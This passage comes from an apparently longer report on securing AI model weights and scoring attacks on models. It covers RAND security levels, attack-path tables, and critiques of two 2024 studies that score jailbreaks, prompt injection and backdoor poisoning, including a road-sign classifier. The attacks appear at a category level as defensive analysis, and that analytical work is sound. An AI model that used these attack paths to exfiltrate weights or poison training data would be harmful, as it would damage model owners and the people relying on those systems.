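A company that chooses SL4 gets a long list of measures, but the list doesn't show which attack each measure stops or which component has to provide it. For example, RAND's rules on updates cover firmware, and at SL2 a company has to install security updates on production systems within 21 days, which would help with a known flaw in a server's management controller. But the company can't learn from the levels that the controller can switch off Secure Boot, or that the controller needs protection because the weights pass through the same server.

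A company might count Secure Boot and the IOMMU as two of the four independent layers that SL4 requires, even though an attacker who takes over the controller may defeat both. This would be visible in an attack tree, because taking over the controller would appear under both branches.

The SL5 draft partly restores the connection. It assigns requirements to accelerators, racks and network encryptors, and a buyer can put these requirements into a contract. But it doesn't trace each requirement back through an attack path to a damage scenario, so a supplier who can't meet one can't work out whether another control would do.

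The two approaches can be combined by using the level to define the attacker and the TARA to find the attack paths. The company first rates the harm that a copy of the model could do and uses that rating to choose a level. For every component that handles the weights, it then identifies the attack paths and checks whether an attacker at that level has the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment each path requires. Every path that attacker could carry out needs a control, whatever its risk value.

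The table applies this to four ways of reaching the weights. The first three use the illustrative sums from earlier examples, and the fourth assumes the highest level on every factor. The impact is severe for all four. The last column is a judgement for this example and doesn't come from RAND's scores.

| Path to the weights | Points and feasibility | Risk value | Lowest level that has to stop it |
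|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller open to the internet | 11, high | 5 | SL2 |
| Memory probe fitted by a repair contractor | 24, low | 3 | SL3 |
| Malicious firmware signed with a stolen key | 38, very low | 2 | SL4 |
| Purpose-built equipment that picks up the accelerator's emissions | 57, very low | 2 | SL5 |

A company that treats risks with a value of 3 or higher would deal with the first two paths and accept the others. If it aimed for SL4, it would also have to deal with the stolen key, for example by requiring the chip maker to have two people approve every signature. It could still accept the risk from emissions and record why. Both risks have a value of 2, so the company would treat them differently only because of which attackers it chose to defend against.

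The company can then turn each path into a requirement for a supplier, using the format of targeted attack feasibility from the draft companion to the car standard. For weights at SL4 or SL5, a target of "very low" would be too vague because it covers everything from 25 to 57 points. The contract would have to specify the attacker's means on each of the five factors and require results from tests by people with the same means.

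## Two experiments in scoring attacks on models

A company that has listed the possible attacks on its model has to decide which to deal with first, and many companies use a score for this. Two experiments published in 2024 show how hard it is to score attacks on AI models. One applied four existing scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models and found that the scores hardly differed. The other measured an attack on a model that recognises road signs, and produced several figures for the attacker's effort that the researchers saw no way to combine.

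### Four systems and 56 attacks

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) chose eight published attacks from each of seven types and scored each attack with DREAD, CVSS, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC.

OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, designed its Risk Rating for web applications. The analyst rates each of 15 factors on a scale of up to 10. Eight describe likelihood, such as the attacker's motivation and how easily defenders would notice the attack. The other seven describe impact, including damage to finances and reputation. The score is the average likelihood multiplied by the average impact, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan report it on a scale of up to 10.

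Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. A supplier answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is already using the attack and whether an attacker could automate it. A decision tree then maps the answers to one of four decisions: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate.

The table shows the average of the published scores for each type of attack.

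| Type | What the attacker does | DREAD | OWASP Risk Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | Bypasses safety training with access to the weights | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Black-box jailbreak | Does the same using only queries | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in the model's input | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Evasion | Alters text so that a model misclassifies it | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Model extraction | Recovers training data or prompts through queries | 7.0 | 3.6 |
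| Model inference | Finds out whether certain data was used in training | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Corrupts the model, usually through its training data | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan define "model extraction" as copying a model through queries, but none of the eight examples they list under that name involves doing so. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how the four systems would score the theft of a model.

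### How they measured spread

A score that is about the same for every attack can't help anyone set priorities, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured how much each factor varied. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) divided by the average:

CV = standard deviation / mean

If four attacks score 6, 7, 7 and 8 for damage, the mean is 7, the standard deviation is about 0.7 and the CV is 10 per cent. If they score 1, 4, 9 and 10, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 3.7 and the CV is 61 per cent.

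CVSS and SSVC use categories such as "low" and "high", so Mansour Bahar and Wazan used entropy instead:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of attacks in each category. If all eight attacks of a type are in the same category, H is 0. If seven are in one category and one is in another, H is 0.54, and if they split evenly between two, H is 1.

### The results by factor

All 56 attacks have DREAD scores between 5.6 and 8.0. The last column of the table below gives the lowest and highest CV that Mansour Bahar and Wazan found within a single type of attack. The other figures are calculated from their published scores.

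| DREAD factor | Lowest and highest score | Mean | CV, all 56 attacks | CV within a type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 6–9 | 7.7 | 10% | 5–13% |
| Reproducibility | 5–9 | 7.6 | 15% | 7–18% |
| Exploitability | 5–9 | 7.2 | 11% | 9–14% |
| Affected users | 6–9 | 7.3 | 11% | 7–12% |
| Discoverability | 4–7 | 5.3 | 11% | 6–13% |

Reproducibility varies most of the five factors. Mansour Bahar and Wazan report a CV of 21 per cent for the reproducibility of prompt injection, but their scores give about 15 per cent, so the table omits the 21 per cent figure. They conclude that the other four factors are unsuitable for ranking attacks, and that reproducibility is not much better because it varies too unevenly between attack types.

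Several CVSS factors hardly vary. The attack vector is "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and none affects availability. Fifty attacks require no action from anyone but the attacker. The most useful factor is attack complexity, which is high for 27 attacks and low for 29.

In the OWASP system, skill, motivation and opportunity also vary little within most types. The impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability have higher CVs, partly because dividing by a small mean produces a large percentage. For white-box jailbreaks, the availability scores range only from 1 to 4, yet their CV is 56 per cent. A factor can therefore have a high CV even if it hardly matters for the attacks being scored.

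SSVC rates 47 attacks "immediate", eight "scheduled" and one "defer". A list that marks 84 per cent of attacks as urgent wouldn't be much help to a supplier with a small security team.

### Three raters averaged into one

Rating 56 attacks with four scoring systems would take human experts months, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI do it. They averaged the three ratings for each factor and rounded the result, which removes some of the differences they wanted to measure.

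For example, the CV of the damage scores for white-box jailbreaks is 11 per cent with GPT-4o's ratings, 18 per cent with Llama's and just under 10 per cent with Perplexity's. With the averaged ratings, it is 9.4 per cent, lower than for any single rater. The three sets of ratings partly differed on which attacks were worse, so their differences cancelled out in the average.

The effect is stronger for categories. At least one rater classified the attack vector as "local" for six of the eight evasion attacks, but after averaging, all eight are "network". For all eight white-box jailbreaks, GPT-4o rated the impact on confidentiality as high, while the other two raters rated it as none. The average is "low", which no rater chose, and the entropy is 0, as if they had agreed completely.

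Averaging the raters' categories can produce a score outside the range of their individual scores. For Soft Prompt Threats, an attack that manipulates the numbers a model converts text into, the three raters' CVSS scores were 7.9, 7.4 and 7.5, but the averaged categories produce 8.5.

The raters also gave some attacks very different severity scores. For an indirect prompt injection, with instructions hidden in a file, the OWASP scores were 1.5 from GPT-4o, 3.7 from Perplexity and 6.6 from Llama. The published average is 3.8. For JudgeDeceiver, an attack on models that grade other models' answers, the DREAD scores ranged from 5.2 to 7.4, almost as wide a range as that of the averaged scores for all 56 attacks.

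### Whether the raters agree

Raters can agree by chance, especially if they give the same answer most of the time. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mansour Bahar and Wazan didn't calculate kappa, but they published each rater's answers. The table uses the SSVC decisions for the 24 jailbreaks and prompt injections.

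| Raters | Same decision | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Llama | 13 of 24 | 12.1 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o and Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 11.0 | 0.16 |
| Llama and Perplexity | 20 of 24 | 16.9 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o agreed with the other two raters barely more often than chance would predict. This version of kappa counts a small difference, such as "scheduled" versus "defer", as full disagreement, but many of the differences were large. For SCAV, a white-box jailbreak, one rater chose "immediate", another "scheduled" and the third "defer".

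The list includes one attack twice, as model extraction and as model inference, which shows whether a rater scores the same attack consistently. The published DREAD ratings are the same both times. With the OWASP system, Llama's ratings rise from 5 to 9 for non-compliance and from 5 to 8 for ease of exploitation.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the raters' reasoning and asked them to reconsider apparent mistakes. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP scores, they asked it for different ones, and it changed three of its ratings. Some of the remaining spread in the scores may therefore come from the researchers' instructions.

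They also tested their method on nine known software flaws that already had human ratings. Under CVSS, the AI ratings matched the human ones on every factor for seven of the nine flaws, but under SSVC they did so for only one. The CVSS ratings of old flaws are public, so the AI systems may have memorized them in training. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the mismatches mainly to changes since humans rated the flaws. That is plausible when an attack is no longer in use, but it doesn't explain why a flaw's technical impact would change from total to partial. They did not run this test for DREAD or OWASP Risk Rating.

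### When similar scores are correct

Even perfect raters might give these attacks similar scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan favoured attacks that researchers had recently published or demonstrated in practice, so they left out most of the weak ones. They also chose mainly attacks on models that people use over the internet. Extracting the key from Tesla's computer would have the attack vector "physical", and an analyst could classify Rowhammer on a shared GPU as "local". The selection of attacks explains the lack of variety in attack vectors more than CVSS does.

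Measuring spread within each type also hides differences between types. All 16 extraction and inference attacks have a high impact on confidentiality, and all eight evasion attacks have none. The entropy within each of these three types is therefore 0, which is correct because attacks that recover secret data all affect confidentiality. Across all 56 attacks, the entropy of confidentiality impact is 1.41, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three categories.

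The OWASP averages also separate the types, with poisoning at 4.2 and evasion at 2.8, while the DREAD averages are 7.2 and 7.0. The OWASP gap is wider partly because that system multiplies likelihood and impact, so a high value for one doesn't hide a low value for the other. But its higher score for poisoning isn't entirely justified. Mansour Bahar and Wazan define skill as the expertise an attack needs and count a high value towards likelihood, so a more difficult attack is scored as more likely. The effect is small because skill is only one of eight likelihood factors.

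A large spread doesn't prove that a score is good either. Rolling a ten-sided die for each rating would give a CV of about 52 per cent, far above that of any DREAD factor. To check whether a score is right, researchers would have to compare it with something independent of it, such as the harm attacks have caused or how often they succeed.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan's evidence therefore shows that DREAD is of little use for choosing among these attacks, but not that all four systems fail. They suggest that new scores include an attack's success rate, which the attack-potential table also lacks. They acknowledge that this is hard to measure, partly because a jailbreak that fails once may work after several attempts. They also suggest adding more levels to factors such as attack complexity. That would increase the spread of scores but also give raters more opportunities to disagree.

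### Measuring an attack on a road-sign model

In the second experiment, the researchers ran an attack and measured it instead of asking for opinions. *RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) proposes a Risk Measurement Framework for machine-learning models and uses automated driving as its example. The framework follows ISO/IEC 27004, a standard for measuring how well an organisation protects its information. The analyst chooses attributes, measures each one, combines the measurements where possible, and interprets the result using criteria set in advance.

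Four attributes describe damage:

- Accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly.
- Precision is the share of the images assigned to a class that belong there.
- Recall is the share of a class's images that the model recognises.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall.

Schröder and Breier measure effort by the attack time, the computing resources, and the number of steps needed for the attacker's knowledge, goal and choice of target. A step might be choosing a backdoor or training a substitute model.

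They tested the framework on a small neural network that classifies German road signs. Using an open-source library of attacks, they poisoned half of the training images so that the network would classify images with the backdoor as one particular sign. The attack was a clean-label one, which alters images without giving them visibly wrong labels. The network had no defences, because they wanted to find the most damage an attack could do and the least effort it would take.

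| Measure | Original data | Poisoned data | 1 minus the poisoned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average recall | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

To measure the damage, the framework subtracts each poisoned value from 1, as in the last column, and adds the results:

damage = 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89

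Schröder and Breier report a sum of 4.62, but four numbers between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4. For the original data they report 0.1, while the table gives 0.22. These errors don't change the conclusion that the attack worked. However, all four measures come from the same set of predictions, so the sum largely counts the same mistakes four times.

The attack took 21 steps: ten for knowledge, six for the goal and five for the choice of target. Training the network together with the attack took 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, and used 9 per cent of the processor's capacity and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory.

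Schröder and Breier classify the risk as critical, the highest of three levels in a scheme from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. They acknowledge that they lack comparable data from other attacks and can't yet build a risk matrix, so the rating is a judgement about one attack on an undefended network. The damage figure also excludes the consequences on the road. It would be the same whether the model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign or one speed limit sign for another.

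### Why the effort stays in separate numbers

The framework produces four results, one for damage and three for effort (steps, time and computing resources). Schröder and Breier don't add the three effort results together because they see no consistent way to convert between steps, seconds, megabytes and percentages.

The points in the attack-potential table set fixed trade-offs between different obstacles to an attack. An attack that takes six months instead of one scores 13 points more, while one that needs a team of experts instead of a layman scores 8 more. The scoring therefore makes five more months a bigger obstacle than having to find several experts. That may be true for a hobbyist, and a company with a security department might also find it easier to assign the experts than to spend the extra months.

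A sum has the advantage of making any two attacks comparable. The framework, by contrast, can't rank an attack that takes 21 steps and 17 minutes against one that takes 15 steps and five hours. It can rank two attacks only when one needs no more of anything than the other, which is also the condition in Breier and Hou's rule of path dominance.

Measured numbers can also look more objective than they are. One analyst could divide an attack into ten steps and another could divide the same attack into thirty, and a single step might take a minute or a month. The 17 minutes include the network's normal training, which the victim would usually carry out and pay for.

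More importantly, the measurements leave out how the attacker gets control of half the training images. The attack-potential ratings below are illustrative. If the images are on a carmaker's own servers, the attack might take a proficient attacker (3 points) up to a month (4) and require restricted knowledge (3) and standard equipment, with difficult access (10). The total is 20, which makes feasibility low. If the carmaker downloads a collection that the attacker has published, the attack might take a proficient attacker (3) only a week (1), with easy access (1). The total is 5, which makes feasibility high. Schröder and Breier's framework would give the same three effort values in both cases.

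### Why people still use DREAD

The main criticism of DREAD, which long predates language models, is that its scales have few fixed points, so one analyst's 5 for damage may be another's 8. Microsoft itself had stopped using it by about 2008 because the ratings were inconsistent and led to arguments.

Discoverability is especially controversial, because a company can lower its score by keeping a flaw secret. Some organisations therefore always set it to 10 or leave it out. For the stolen signing key, setting it to 10 would raise the illustrative DREAD score from 7 to 8.4.

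Discoverability also caused confusion in the 2024 experiment. GPT-4o at first gave one jailbreak an 8 for this factor because researchers already knew about the attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan considered this a misunderstanding, and GPT-4o lowered its rating to 5. But the original 8 was arguably more accurate, because the attack had been published with its code and an attacker wouldn't have to discover it.

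DREAD remains popular because it is easy to use. Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Securing Educational LLMs* to rate fifty attacks on language models used in education to tutor students, mark work and help with administration. They chose DREAD because it is flexible and its results are easy to interpret, which helps institutions identify urgent risks quickly. This is useful for a university without a large security team.

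Their assessment rates four attacks as critical: token smuggling (disguising forbidden words so that a filter misses them), adversarial prompts, direct prompt injection and multi-step jailbreaks. All four work through text entered into the model. Prioritizing them seems sensible for a university, since any student with an account could try them.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan's scores suggest that DREAD's five criteria are not independent of each other, contrary to another claim by Zahid and colleagues. Across the 56 scored attacks, damage and affected users have a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation between reproducibility and exploitability is 0.67. If two criteria mostly measure the same thing, DREAD counts it twice. However, these scores are averaged AI ratings, and human raters might separate the criteria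 better.

### Scores designed for AI

OWASP has been developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts with a CVSS score and adds factors for AI agents, such as how independently they act and which tools they can use. These factors matter because a prompt injection can have the same CVSS attack vector and complexity in a chatbot that only writes text as in an agent that can delete a company's files.

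However, adding factors doesn't make a score more consistent. An analyst has to judge how independent an agent is, just as a DREAD user has to judge damage, and the score still depends partly on the CVSS ratings. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's raters often disagreed on those ratings too, even though CVSS offers only a few categories for each factor.

A company can test this before it adopts a score. It could give several analysts the same written description of an agent and a dozen attacks on it, including some that the company knows are weak, and have each analyst rate the attacks independently. It should keep the individual ratings, because an average would hide disagreements. If the analysts disagree mostly about one factor, the company can define that factor's levels more precisely and repeat the test. If they agree but rate the weak attacks as highly as the others, the score itself is the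 problem.
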